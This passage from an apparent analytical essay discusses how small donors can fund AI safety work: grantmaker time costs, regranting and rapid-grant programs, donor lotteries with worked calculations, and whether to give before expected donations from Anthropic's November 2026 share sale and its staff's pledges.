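| $120,000 | 1 day |
| $500,000 | about 4 days |

If a grantmaker spends a whole day on a $5,000 request, each dollar granted has to add 24 times as much good as a dollar of the usual grants to make up for the lost day. If only one in five such requests is worth funding, and each takes a day to review, each dollar granted has to add 120 times as much.

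The cutoff rises as funders get richer. Manifund estimates that about 75 of Coefficient's staff work on AI, counting support staff. If they grant $1 billion this year, that is about $6,700 per hour of staff time. *What's the median amount a grantmaker gives per year?* (2019) quotes an older estimate by Vipul Naik of $1,000 to $3,000 an hour at three large foundations.

A funder could decide faster. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (Zach Stein-Perlman, 2026) proposes funding small requests if the project is in scope, seems great, and could hardly turn out worse than burning the money. This rule doesn't help with projects that could do damage, and a funder known for saying yes quickly will attract people who take advantage of that.

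The main obstacle to large funders making small grants is probably the time needed to find and evaluate them, rather than approval. Coefficient Giving's *Our Grantmaking So Far* describes a rule that let program officers make up to 10% of their grants with only basic checks. For someone moving $30 million, that is $3 million, or 600 grants of $5,000, which is more than anyone has time to find and read. Large funders tend to set a minimum instead (Manifund says that Longview rarely considers grants under $200,000), or they give a lump sum to someone else to divide up. Open Philanthropy gave FAR.AI $12 million for this purpose, but according to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking*, FAR.AI had only enough staff to consider researchers nominated by trusted experts.

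### What people in the field know

A donor who has worked with an applicant may already know most of what a grantmaker would need to investigate. Evan Hubinger, the main early funder of the research group Timaeus, had mentored its founder, Jesse Hoogland, at MATS. He had seen how Hoogland worked, and a grantmaker could have learned this only secondhand.

In late 2024, a grantmaker on Open Philanthropy's AI governance team, writing in a personal capacity, argued that people who work on AI risk should make at least some of their donations within the field, because they hear about projects before funders do and can judge them better than most donors can. The grantmaker thought the best candidates were opportunities that a large funder might not find or approve in time, such as an event with a fixed date, one person's project or a change of career. Several senior colleagues had disagreed with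 the grantmaker about this.

The grantmaker wasn't giving that year but expected to find an excellent use for a five-figure gift within a few years, because they had often seen very good work that Open Philanthropy couldn't fund or couldn't fund quickly enough. So even someone whose job is to look for such work may only occasionally find a gift worth spending their savings on.

Many people in AI safety prefer to give to something else, such as global health, in case they are wrong about AI, to show good faith, or to keep up their own morale. The grantmaker replied that they might need only part of their donations for those purposes. Spreading money across causes also makes more sense for a large foundation than for one person, just as few people would split their working week among several causes. The comparison with work is imperfect, because people get better at a job by doing it full-time,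 while a dollar does as much good from a generalist as from a specialist. But the specialist knows more about where to send it. Specialists who want to do the most good on average should use that knowledge, though those who would hate to have spent both their career and their savings on a mistake have a reason to give elsewhere.

The information may also be worth less than insiders expect. In 2023 Manifund gave Joel Becker about $50,000 to grant as he saw fit. He expected his unusually large professional network to be his main advantage, but in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, Becker (2023) concluded that he had been "pretty wrong" about this. Of his eight grants, one came from asking his network for recommendations and one from something he would have known anyway. He guessed that his network helped less than he expected because he had met too few people in person that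 year and his budget was too small for the opportunities his contacts knew about.

But three of the eight recipients asked for money only because of Becker. A fund that waits for applications would have missed them. So an insider may contribute more by noticing who should apply than by judging proposals better than a professional would.

Becker also expected the value of one person's grants to fall quickly, because the first few use up the best opportunities that person knows about. Manifund similarly says that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. For someone with $5,000 a year to give, the advantage might apply to only one project.

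### Programs that make small grants

Programs built for this work now do much of it. On Manifund, a regrantor proposes a grant and publicly explains the reasons for it. Manifund's staff check that the grant is legal, genuine and in line with the organization's mission, then send the money. Manifund asks donors to the program for an extra 5% toward its own costs.

BlueDot Impact's "rapid grants" are smaller. The first 77 came to just over $50,000, or about $650 each, and mostly paid for computing, according to BlueDot Impact's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*. They now go up to $20,000, and the application takes about 15 minutes. The table combines the running totals in BlueDot Impact's *Grants* with Manifund's figures:

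| Program | Money granted | Average grant | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot rapid grants | $4.3M in 1,359 grants | $3,200 | 5 days on average |
| BlueDot career transition grants | $5.3M in 84 grants | $63,000 | 12 days on average |
| Manifund regrantors, April 2025 to June 2026 | $2.0M in 146 grants | $14,000 | often days |
| LTFF, 2025 | $1.2M in 20 grants | $60,000 | – |

About three-quarters of the Manifund grants were for $10,000 or less, but $365,000 went to one research group, Forethought. SFF also has about 40 "speculators" who can approve grants between its main rounds, with roughly $20 million among them.

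The LTFF struggled to stay quick as it grew. It made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023, and its former chair wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that it had failed to remain fast and reliable. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, aims to answer applicants in six to eight weeks but warns that it is currently slower.

These programs leave a much smaller niche for individuals than there was in 2023. Suppose a donor hears that an acquaintance needs $3,000 to run an experiment. The donor can pay, or can send the acquaintance a link to BlueDot's form. If BlueDot says yes within a week, the experiment happens and the donor still has $3,000. A gift made without trying this may only save BlueDot money, which is funging on a small scale. (BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* tells applicants that they needn't show their move would be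 impossible without a grant, so BlueDot will sometimes pay for things that would have happened anyway.)

EA Funds argues that most individuals would do better to give through a fund. Someone without good contacts tends to find the organizations with communications staff, which are often the ones that need donations least. EA Funds made an exception for well-connected donors who know the field, even though it was raising money when it wrote this.

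Small donors can still help some people whom larger programs miss. Someone may need an answer by tomorrow, or may never think of applying. BlueDot can't send money to 23 countries, including China and India, though private donors may face legal limits there too. A donor may also know that a program misjudged someone, though funding that person is risky.

Paying an individual from a donor-advised fund can be awkward, since the recipient usually isn't a charity. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* offers a workaround in which people with a significant amount to give choose the grants themselves and Manifund handles the legal side.

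### Three early gifts

People who make such gifts often compare themselves to angel investors, who put small sums into companies before anyone else will. The comparison is about timing, so the question for each success is what would have happened without the early money.

Manifund's favorite example is Timaeus, which got its first $143,000 from regrantors, $455,000 from SFF a few months later, and $3.5 million from Coefficient in 2025. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) credits Timaeus with a fifth of the $160 million grant to Resolution, the group it merged into. That share, $32 million, is 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023, so Manifund values the regrantors' $143,000 at $7.6 million.

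The multiple would be too high even if Timaeus were a startup. It is based on the assumption that Timaeus sold the same share of itself each year. If that share was 20%, three later rounds would have diluted the first investors by about half, and the multiple would be 27. More importantly, a grant pays for future work, and the multiple would be the same even if Resolution wasted all the money.

It also leaves out what would have happened otherwise. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, an earlier review for Manifund, Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have found its later funding anyway. Hoogland says the first grant let the team start months sooner, and is fairly sure it helped with SFF. Suppose there was a 20% chance that the project would never have started without the regrantors, and that otherwise their money added four months to a five-year project. Their money would then account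 for 0.2 + 0.8 × 4/60, or about 25%, of what Timaeus achieved. If the chance was only 5%, the share would be about 11%. The grant could still be excellent in either case.

Robert Long got $7,200 from Becker in October 2023 for five weeks of research on AI consciousness, when he would otherwise have been applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and assessed the welfare of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Long was already a leading expert with contacts at the AI companies, so he might well have founded Eleos anyway. But even if the grant raised the chance of Eleos existing by only one percentage point, it was worth making as long as Eleos does more good than $720,000 given elsewhere.

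ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, already had 26,000 subscribers and a budget of $35,000 a year when the regrantors Becker and Hubinger began giving it a total of about $37,000. The money let its founder do less paid consulting. It now has five full-time staff and support from Coefficient and Macroscopic, among others. There is decent evidence that nobody else was about to fund it at the time. Becker thought foundations avoided China because they lacked expertise and feared the politics. By December 2023, other funders had also supported most of the projects he had funded, with ChinaTalk the notable exception.

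Becker also left some projects he liked to people better placed to judge them, and all of those got funded. Linch's *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (2022) notes that if one grantmaker misses an outstanding project, another will probably fund it. If another funder would have paid anyway, the first donor mostly gets the project funded sooner and saves the applicant and other funders time.

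Early donations can also attract more money than a project needs. The researcher Gavin Leech asked for between $8,000 and $17,000 to write a review of AI safety research. Two regrantors gave $9,000, Open Philanthropy noticed and added $5,000, and other donors gave $12,000. Leech received $9,000 more than the most he had asked for and put the excess toward the next year's edition.

### Friends, hindsight and lost hours

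People who know an applicant well enough to skip the investigation are often the applicant's friends. Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest would also exclude many of the best-informed people, so Linch decided to recuse himself always for a romantic partner, nearly always for an employer or housemate, and probably for a close friend. In other cases he disclosed the relationship and took part in the decision. A private donor has no committee to take over the decision, but can ask someone who has never met the applicant to read the proposal.

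Success stories are a poor guide to how well regrantors choose. Manifund picked its best examples from 331 grants to 201 projects after seeing the results. It argues that a few successes can prove a program's value because most of the good comes from a few grants. That would be true if the successes were due to the regrantors' judgment, but some could be luck. If one in 50 new projects chosen at random would go on to raise millions, about four of 201 would do so by chance, and the rate may be higher in a field growing this fast.

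Research also takes time. Someone who earns $75 an hour and spends 20 hours choosing where to give $5,000 could have worked those hours and given $6,500, so the research has to make the gift at least 30% better. If the hours would otherwise go to safety research, the improvement may need to be larger. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2025) advises small donors to do only as much checking as is worth the time. Becker was less worried about the time, because his hours on grants had mostly replaced reading posts that didn't affect any decision.

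The results of small grants are harder to find than the names of the recipients. Manifund's public list of regrants gives the amounts and reasons but not the results, and the LTFF's last detailed report stops at March 2024. Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* recommended the LTFF as a top-rated fund, partly because it had high-quality applicants. That supports giving to the fund as it was then, but good applicants might have found money elsewhere.

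A better test could use data that already exist. In July 2026 grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, finished giving $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants. Its reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. Following these and the funded projects for two years would show how many of the unfunded ones went ahead anyway. Meanwhile, a small donor who works in the field could check whether they know any of the endorsed applicants who got nothing.

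## Can a donor lottery pay for a large funder's depth of research?

In a donor lottery, people put money into a common pot, and a random draw picks one of them to decide where all of it goes. Each person's chance of winning equals their share of the pot. A small donor who wins controls enough money to justify weeks of research, and those who lose don't have to do any.

### How a lottery works

A charity or the holder of a donor-advised fund usually runs the draw:

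1. The organizer announces the size of the pot, the deadline and a public source of random numbers.
2. Donors give money to the organizer, and each gets a block of numbers in proportion to the gift.
3. At a set time the source produces a number, and whoever holds it wins.
4. The winner does some research and recommends grants from the pot.
5. The organizer checks that the grants are legal and pays them.

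The organizer has no legal duty to follow the winner's recommendation, so entrants rely on its reputation. If donors fill only part of the pot, a guarantor covers the rest and holds the unsold numbers. If one of those numbers is drawn, no donor wins. This happened with a $100,000 pot in 2019, and the organizers kept the money to help guarantee later pots, according to *Announcing the 2019-20 Donor Lottery* (2019).

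*Why you should give to a donor lottery this Giving Season* (Deere and Vollmer, 2020) gives the example of someone who puts $1,000 into a $100,000 pot. This person has a 1% chance of directing $100,000, so on average they still direct $1,000. If they would spend 50 hours on research after winning, they can expect to spend half an hour on average. Spending 50 hours researching a direct gift of $1,000 would make no sense, because at $75 an hour the time would be worth $3,750.

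A donor entering a lottery has little reason to care what the other entrants would fund. If ten people put in $10,000 each, each has a 90% chance that someone else will direct their $10,000 and a 10% chance of directing $90,000 of other people's money. The expected loss and the expected gain are both $9,000. The other entrants' choices do matter if one of them might use the pot to fund something harmful that needs a large sum.

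### When entering beats giving directly

Let x be the donor's stake, P the pot, and g the good a dollar from the pot would do if the donor won, as a multiple of what a dollar does in the donor's direct gift. Let H be the hours of research after a win, h the hours the donor would spend choosing a direct gift, s the hours it takes to enter, and w the value of an hour. Measured in dollars given directly:

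gain from entering = x × (g − 1) + w × (h − s − H × x / P)

For the $1,000 stake in a $100,000 pot, assume that entering takes one hour, a win leads to 50 hours of research, a direct gift takes two hours, and time is worth $75 an hour. The expected gain from entering is then $1,000 × (g − 1) + $37.50, where g is how much good the winner's choice does per dollar relative to the direct gift. Entering is slightly better even if the research improves nothing, because it saves half an hour on average. If the winner's choice does twice as much good per dollar, as Deere and Vollmer supposed, the gain is $1,037.50. But someone who would otherwise repeat last year's gift without any research saves no time by entering, so g has to be above about 1.11 for entering to be better.

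g can also be below 1. Suppose the donor's favorite group can use only $20,000 at 10 units of good per dollar, and the next best option does 6. A $100,000 pot then does 6.8 units per dollar on average, while a direct gift of $1,000 does 10. A lottery therefore suits people who would otherwise give to organizations too large to notice the difference. It doesn't suit someone who knows of a small project that is short of money.

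### How large should a donor be?

In *Risk-neutral donors should plan to make bets at the margin*, Carl Shulman, who proposed donor lotteries, estimated that the donor size that did the most good per dollar in 2016 was between $100,000 and $100 million. Smaller donors can't afford to do much research, call for proposals or fund a new position, while much larger ones run out of the best opportunities and have more to lose from a controversial grant.

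Large funders also had little staff time for each dollar they granted. Shulman estimated that Open Philanthropy was granting well over $1,000 for every hour its staff worked, so a smaller donor could investigate more thoroughly. A large funder could have hired the researcher if the extra research was worth paying for, but Shulman answered that a new hire takes up senior managers' time and puts the whole organization's reputation at risk, while an independent donor does neither.

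His main example was a donor-advised fund that Nick Beckstead had managed with an anonymous partner since 2012. The two met every three weeks and supported groups working on AI risk years before Open Philanthropy did. Beckstead said such promising and neglected opportunities became harder to find once Open Philanthropy arrived.

Shulman advised small donors to enter lotteries in stages. Someone with $1,000 could enter a lottery for $100,000, and decide only after winning whether to gamble again for $1 million. If the best group to fund needs just a few hundred thousand dollars, a 10% chance of $1 million may do less good than a certain $100,000.

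Large AI safety funders now have even less time per dollar than they did then. Coefficient's AI staff are granting about $6,700 per hour of work this year, while a lottery winner who spends 50 hours on $100,000 grants only $2,000 an hour. But the winner lacks the comparisons and confidential information that Coefficient's grantmakers have.

The top of Shulman's range has probably risen. In 2016, Open Philanthropy expected to have roughly $100 million ready to grant across all its causes, apart from GiveWell's charities. Coefficient now expects to commit about ten times that to AI safety alone in one year. At the bottom of the range, $100,000 gives a donor less of an advantage than it did, because several programs now look for small projects full-time. But a lottery winner with $100,000 could now join Lightcone Commons and see far more proposals than they could find alone.

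### From a casino to $2 million pots

Shulman's first version of the idea, in *If big donors have much better opportunities than small donors* (2014), was for a small donor to use a casino or financial derivatives to get a 1/n chance of making a donation n times as large. Taxes and transaction costs would take part of the money. He proposed a cheaper method in *Creating a donor-advised fund lottery* (2016).

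Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, ran the first lottery through his own donor-advised fund in January 2017. Eighteen people put in between $100 and $5,050 each, for a total of $45,650. Christiano had planned a $100,000 pot but cut it to the amount contributed, so that somebody was certain to win and he took no risk. He wrote in *Donor lottery details* that organizing it took him three to four hours.

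The Centre for Effective Altruism took over the lottery, and Giving What We Can ran it later. Giving What We Can's *Donor Lottery* lists 16 more draws, all in January:

| Year | Pots |
|---|---|
| 2018 | $100,000 |
| 2019 | $100,000 and $500,000 |
| 2020 | $100,000 and $500,000 |
| 2021 | $20,000, $100,000 and $500,000 |
| 2022 | $100,000, $500,000 and $2 million |
| 2023 | $100,000, $500,000 and $2 million |
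| 2024 | $100,000 |
| 2025 | $200,000 |

These pots total $7.4 million. But Giving What We Can's *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025) counts only $4.7 million in winnings, so pots worth about $2.7 million apparently had no winner.

The pot shrank in 2024 because the previous guarantor had stopped guaranteeing it. The organizers said in *The 2023 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open* that this had nothing to do with the lottery itself. *The 2024 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open* (2024) reports that 21 donors gave $108,578 toward a $200,000 pot in the last round. There was a 46% chance that nobody would win, but an anonymous donor won.

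Giving What We Can then dropped the lottery to focus on its giving pledge. In April 2025 it was discussing a handover with EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism, but there is no sign of a public lottery since then, including in 2026.

### What the winners did

Timothy Telleen-Lawton won the first lottery with a stake of $5,050. He writes in *Donor lottery debrief* that he would otherwise have spent a couple of hours choosing among organizations he already knew. Instead he gave $25,000 to the Czech Association for Effective Altruism, which he had gotten to know while teaching at workshops near Prague. The money let it hire its first paid staff, which he thinks would otherwise have taken at least eight months longer. The group later helped organize a summer school on AI alignment. In 2020 he gave the remaining $23,500 to Epidemic Forecasting, a new project that advised governments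 on the pandemic.

He took more than three years to give it all away, because he no longer wanted to support well-known groups that large funders were already funding. If a donation loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, a dollar given after three years is worth about half as much, so he would have had to find something about twice as good to break even. In AI safety, where many people think the next few years matter most, delay could easily lose more value than the research adds. He thinks his biggest mistake was not telling more people that he was looking for projects.

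The next table shows what three later winners had recommended by November 2020, according to Deere and Vollmer.

| Winner | Draw | Pot | Grants by November 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Gleave | 2018 | $100,000 | $100,000 to four groups working on global catastrophic risks, AI and wild animals |
| Ross Rheingans-Yoo | 2019 | $500,000 | $366,400 to four groups working on COVID-19 and one on farmed animals |
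| Beth Barnes | 2020 | $500,000 | $40,430 to employ a researcher on AI safety for a year |

Between 8% and 28% of the $507,000 they had recommended clearly went to AI safety, through Barnes's grant and whatever Gleave gave to the research group AI Impacts.

Gleave (2018) published his reasoning in *2017 donor lottery report* about ten months after the draw. He wrote it partly for other donors, since several of the groups he chose still needed money. He later joined the committee of the Long-Term Future Fund. Rheingans-Yoo (2020) asked for proposals that other funders undervalued in *2018-19 Donor Lottery Report, pt. 2*. After winning $500,000 in 2021, Patrick asked the effective altruism community for ideas in *What would you do if you had half a million dollars?* A donor with $1,000 would probably have got far fewer answers.

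Much less is known about the largest pots. According to the encyclopedia entry *Donor lotteries*, two donors won the right to direct $2.5 million in January 2022, more than all the earlier winners combined. But AnonymousEAForumAccount (2025) noted in *Donor Lotteries Aren't Worth the Effort* that, as of early 2025, no lottery after the 2018–19 one had a published report. Some winners still had money left to give in April 2025.

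### Would a random winner do better than a fund manager?

AnonymousEAForumAccount argued that a donor lottery picks its grantmaker at random, while a fund picks its managers for their skill. They doubted that a typical entrant could make better grants than an EA Funds manager after 40 hours of research. An entrant might manage it after 500 hours, but at $75 an hour that time is worth $37,500, more than a third of a $100,000 pot.

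Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied that a winner doesn't have to outperform anyone. Someone who takes a 10% chance of having ten times as much to give can follow the same plan as before, and does a tenth of the work on average because they only do it if they win. The winner can still give everything to a fund if that looks best.

AnonymousEAForumAccount worried that lottery winners would overrate their own judgment, and knew of no evidence that any had deferred to EA Funds. If winners did overrate their judgment, letting them choose where to give would reduce the good their donations do. For example, if a fund does 10 units of good per dollar, and half of all winners give to it while the other half choose grants that do 7, the average is 8.5.

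Winners who defer to a fund may still benefit from doing research, because they have to decide which fund to trust. One winner of a $500,000 pot, who learned what a "theory of change" was only after winning, looked into several funds and concluded that one they might otherwise have given to had probably been unreliable at the time. Such checks are more useful now that the LTFF has closed and its successor has almost no track record.

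Winning a large sum doesn't guarantee that a person will do the research. Jeff Kaufman, a longtime donor, used to give away about as much each year as a small donor lottery pays out. He didn't spend much time choosing where to give, and he thinks he gave to the same places he would have chosen with far less money.

### What the losers give up

In *Mildly Against Donor Lotteries*, Kaufman objects mainly that lotteries are hard to explain. A friend who asks where you gave this year may conclude that you gambled the money away, and still won't know where to give. If you name a charity and explain your choice, you may persuade the friend to support it too. Defenders of lotteries suggest giving between 10% and half of the money directly, so that you always have an answer for the friend.

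Some people would hate to lose every year. A donor with a 1% chance of winning each year has a 67% chance of never winning in 40 years. Putting the same $1,000 into a $20,000 pot cuts this to 13%, though the winner then has less reason to do research. Deere and Vollmer recommended choosing a pot that gave a donor a 1% to 30% chance of winning.

Lotteries also replace many people's decisions with one person's. Past winners usually supported between one and four recipients, while a hundred separate donors might have noticed many more. One critic expected the losers to stop thinking about where to give, and suspected that one of them would have written a better report than the winner. Vollmer replied that many people doing shallow research tend to duplicate each other's work, and that there would be many winners each year if most donors took part. In practice, there were at most three pots a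 year.

Vollmer agreed that a donor with an unusual idea that nobody else is likely to fund should pay for it directly. Owen Cotton-Barratt, responding to Shulman, suggested that people who work in a field set aside some money for small opportunities they come across. They could put the rest into a lottery.

### A lottery, a fund or a friend?

A donor who already trusts someone else's judgment doesn't need a lottery. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky considered entering one with his own donations, but was leaning toward giving the money to a person who shared his values and might see opportunities he would miss. He thought this was a better way to pool money for anyone who had such a person in mind. That person could then enter a lottery with the combined sum.

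Manifund's regrantors offer something similar to donors who don't have such a friend. A pooled fund also requires trust in its managers, but it can start making grants at once and doesn't depend on a winner's spare time. A lottery makes most sense for someone who doesn't know whom to trust and would actually do the research after winning. If 50 hours of work costs 3.75% of a $100,000 pot, the research is worthwhile if the winner's grants do about 4% more good per dollar than a fund's would and aren't delayed much.

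Since there is no public lottery to join, interested donors would have to organize their own. Ten people with $5,000 each could create a $50,000 pot, enough for the winner to take part in Lightcone Commons. They would need someone to hold the money. Christiano suggested a simpler method that relies on a larger donor who already plans to give to a charity such as MIRI. The entrants give their stakes to MIRI, and the larger donor reduces their own gift by the same amount and sets that money aside for the winner. This is deliberate funging, and the entrants have to trust the larger donor to pay. If the money sits in a donor-advised fund, the winner can't spend it on political candidates, so donors would need to keep any money meant for campaigns out of the pot.

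## Should a small donor give before the money from AI companies arrives?

Anthropic went public in November 2026. Its founders and many of its employees have promised to give away a large part of their shares. Some of them have close ties to effective altruism, so AI safety will probably get part of the money. If AI safety organizations are about to become much richer, a dollar may do more good now than later.

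### What Anthropic and its staff have promised

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. They opened at $111.50 the next day and had fallen to $87.64 by November 23, according to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. All the promises are in shares, so their value moves with the price:

| | At $83 (offer price) | At $87.64 (November 23) | At $95 (early first-day trading) |
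|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70B | $74B | $80B |
| Shares pledged by employees | $20B | $21B | $23B |
| Anthropic's match on those shares | $46B | $49B | $53B |
| Founders' pledge | $112B | $118B | $128B |

The employee figures are the least certain because they rest on an estimate by the news site TechCrunch. Each $1 drop in the share price reduces the combined total of the first three rows by about $1.6 billion.

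Anthropic owns the Public Benefit Fund and has given it 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company. The board may add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rises by half, which would first happen at about $124.50 a share.

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in the matching program. The company matches the shares pledged by longer-serving employees 3:1 and those pledged by newer employees 1:1. *akrolsmir's Shortform* quotes a careers page that limited the 1:1 match to 25% of an employee's shares.

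Anthropic's seven founders hold about 1.69 billion shares and have pledged to donate 80% of them. But according to the company's filing for the share sale, the pledges are voluntary and revocable, with no set timing or recipients (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

Little of this money can move yet. Most shareholders may have to wait until May 17, 2027 to sell, though the wait could end sooner after Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. The founders may have to wait until November 18, 2027 to sell all their shares, but can probably sell some around May. The Public Benefit Fund has no announced timetable. Employees' donor-advised funds don't have to pay out a minimum each year, so that money could stay in the funds long after May.

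Nobody has published more than a guess at how much of the money will go to AI safety. The Public Benefit Fund may contribute very little. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic plans to keep much of its safety research inside the company and has suggested only one use for the fund, which is dealing with AI's effects on jobs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also presented the founders' pledge mainly as a response to the concentration of wealth.

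Employees seem a more likely source because many know people who work in AI safety. But they may give through GiveWell or Coefficient, which also support global health. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* warned in March that much of the money could therefore go to causes unrelated to AI.

### Kaufman's argument for giving early

Jeff Kaufman, who runs a team at the biosecurity group SecureBio, usually gives away half his income. In December 2025 he considered drawing on his savings to give more. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (Kaufman, 2025), he supposed that he had $200,000 to give and that other people would give his preferred charity $1 million that year and $10 million the next. He asked whether he should give the $200,000 all at once or split it evenly between the two years.

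Kaufman compared the percentages. The second $100,000 would increase the charity's funding by 9% in the first year but only 1% in the second. Logarithmic returns, where each doubling of a year's funding does the same amount of good, turn this into a calculation:

good done by the gift = ln(this year's total / $1M) + ln(next year's total / $10M)

| | This year's total | Next year's total | Good done |
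|---|---|---|---|
| Give $200,000 now | $1.2M | $10M | 0.182 |
| Split it evenly | $1.1M | $10.1M | 0.105 |
| Give $200,000 next year | $1M | $10.2M | 0.020 |

Giving everything now does about 1.7 times as much good as splitting it, and 9 times as much as waiting. For a much smaller gift, a dollar given now does about as much good as ten dollars given next year.

Kaufman named three risks: Anthropic could fail, the share sale could take years, or employees could support different work. He cited a prediction market that expected the sale around June 2027 and a possible valuation of $300 billion, but the sale came seven months earlier and at five times that valuation.

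According to Manifund's figures, AI safety funding has also more than tripled since he wrote. On the same assumption, a dollar given in December 2025 was worth more than $3 given this year. About two-thirds of the increase comes from Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation.

### How much more could funding grow?

The growth that has already happened is irrelevant to someone deciding in December 2026. Another tenfold rise would take AI safety funding from about $1.85 billion a year to $18.5 billion, which seems very unlikely by 2027. Employees' pledged shares and the match were worth about $70 billion on November 23. The next table uses made-up percentages to show how much they might add in a year if other funders gave the same as in 2026.

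| Share of the $70B meant for AI safety | Total funding if donors spend 5% of it in a year | Total funding if they spend 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 times 2026 | 1.8 times |
| 30% | 1.6 times | 3.3 times |
| 50% | 1.9 times | 4.8 times |

By Kaufman's reasoning, these multiples also show how many later dollars a dollar now is worth. The left column looks more plausible for 2027, because most employees can't sell before spring and the field is short of grantmakers. Kumar Garg, whose organization matches donors with scientific projects, said that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard" (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first, partly because they are busy, though he expects Anthropic's staff to follow through eventually. Adam Nash,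 who runs Daffy, a provider of donor-advised funds to Anthropic's employees, expects them to give faster than earlier tech donors did. He has an interest in their giving, but he also sees some of it.

The money may also shrink before anyone can give it. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and took in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. A crash in AI shares could hurt existing funders too, since Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. (He and Tuna moved that stake into a nonprofit last year.)

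Even a small chance that funding will fall weakens the case for giving now, because a dollar does more good when funding is scarce. Suppose a dollar's value is inversely proportional to total funding, and there is a 60% chance that funding triples next year, a 30% chance that it stays the same and a 10% chance that it halves. A dollar held until next year then does 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2, or 0.7 times as much good as a dollar given now. Giving now is therefore better by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 3 if funding were certain to triple. If the chances are instead 30%, 40% and 30%, the held dollar does 1.1 times as much good, so waiting is better.

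Large funders also expect this money. One person who replied to Kaufman argued that large funders should already be spending sooner, until a dollar does about as much good this year as next, which would leave small donors nothing to gain from hurrying. Coefficient is doing some of this. Berger said in July that Coefficient might grow a lot, partly because "we want to spend faster in response to these trends". But a funder short of grantmakers can't move all its spending earlier, while a small donor who already knows of a good project can give to it now.

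### Helping organizations get ready

Early gifts could do more than the logarithmic model suggests if they help an organization use later money well. Kaufman found that expanding his own program took time, and he thought gifts that prepared groups to grow would be especially valuable.

GiveDirectly, for example, raised money this year to build a supply chain for many more mobile phones, which people need to receive its cash transfers. For an AI safety group, the equivalent might be hiring an operations manager or training people to supervise new researchers.

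Suppose that spending $100,000 on preparation lets a group do 10 units of good per dollar with an extra $1 million next year, and that the $1 million would otherwise do 6 units per dollar elsewhere. The preparation adds 4 million units, or 40 per dollar. If there is only a 20% chance that the $1 million arrives, the preparation adds an expected 8 units per dollar, which is less than the 10 the group might have done by spending the $100,000 on its current work. Donors should therefore prefer preparations that are useful at the group's present size. A good operations manager would probably be useful even if the group didn't grow, but a five-year lease on a larger office wouldn't.

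An Anthropic employee warned in the spring against treating the share sale as certain, and advised people not to make hard-to-reverse career decisions like those some had made when they were counting on FTX's money. The sale has now happened, but the warning still applies to the donations. Kaufman pointed out that, unlike with FTX, charities wouldn't have to give back donations from legitimately earned Anthropic shares if the company later failed.

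### The case for waiting

By the end of 2027, donors will know much more about which groups Anthropic's employees support. Suppose a donor likes two groups that each raise $1 million this year. One of them will raise $10 million next year, but the donor can't tell which. If the donor waits, they can give to the other group, where a dollar will still do as much good as it does today, so the only downside of waiting is the delay. If that group's usual donors assume that all of AI safety is now well funded and give half as much, a dollar there will do twice as much good as it does today.

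Waiting makes sense only for a donor who will check back later and then give. It also works badly if the donor keeps the money in AI shares, since they would have the most to give when other donors did too. A group that will lose staff in February can't wait for the donor to get better information.

### What donors from Anthropic may not fund

People who own Anthropic shares have a conflict of interest when they fund groups that judge the company or campaign against it. Transformer said that PauseAI, MIRI and Evitable, all critical of the race to build more powerful AI, were unlikely to receive much of the money. It predicted that more would go to alignment research, tests of AI models and policy work that companies can accept.

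Employees could prove this prediction wrong. Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action show that a financial interest in AI doesn't rule out support for regulation. But supporting safeguards is much easier for a shareholder than supporting a halt.

Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He led the latest revision of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how Anthropic manages serious risks, and argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. Critics see this argument as motivated reasoning. One writer who wants more money for lobbying expected most of the money donated by Anthropic's staff to go to technical work, but still thought alignment research was worth doing.

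Karnofsky has acknowledged a related problem. The policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic, but he noted that employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do the reviews. Those nonprofits have different rules:

- METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". It says it is usually stricter than this in practice.
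- The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses gifts from companies that develop the most advanced AI and from their employees.
- Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies.
- The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from these companies' employees in March.

A small donor without ties to an AI company can give to METR or Tarbell without raising this concern. But if AI company employees fund the groups that accept their money, large funders may move some of their own money to the groups that don't accept it.

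The best use of a small gift can change even if the neglected groups don't improve. Suppose a donor thinks a dollar does 10 units of good at a research group and 5 at a group campaigning for a pause. If the research group's funding triples and the campaign's stays the same, the research group's next dollar does about 3.3 units, and the campaign becomes the better choice. The donor has little reason to rush a gift to the campaign, though, because its funding isn't about to rise. A donor who thinks a pause would do harm should still give elsewhere.

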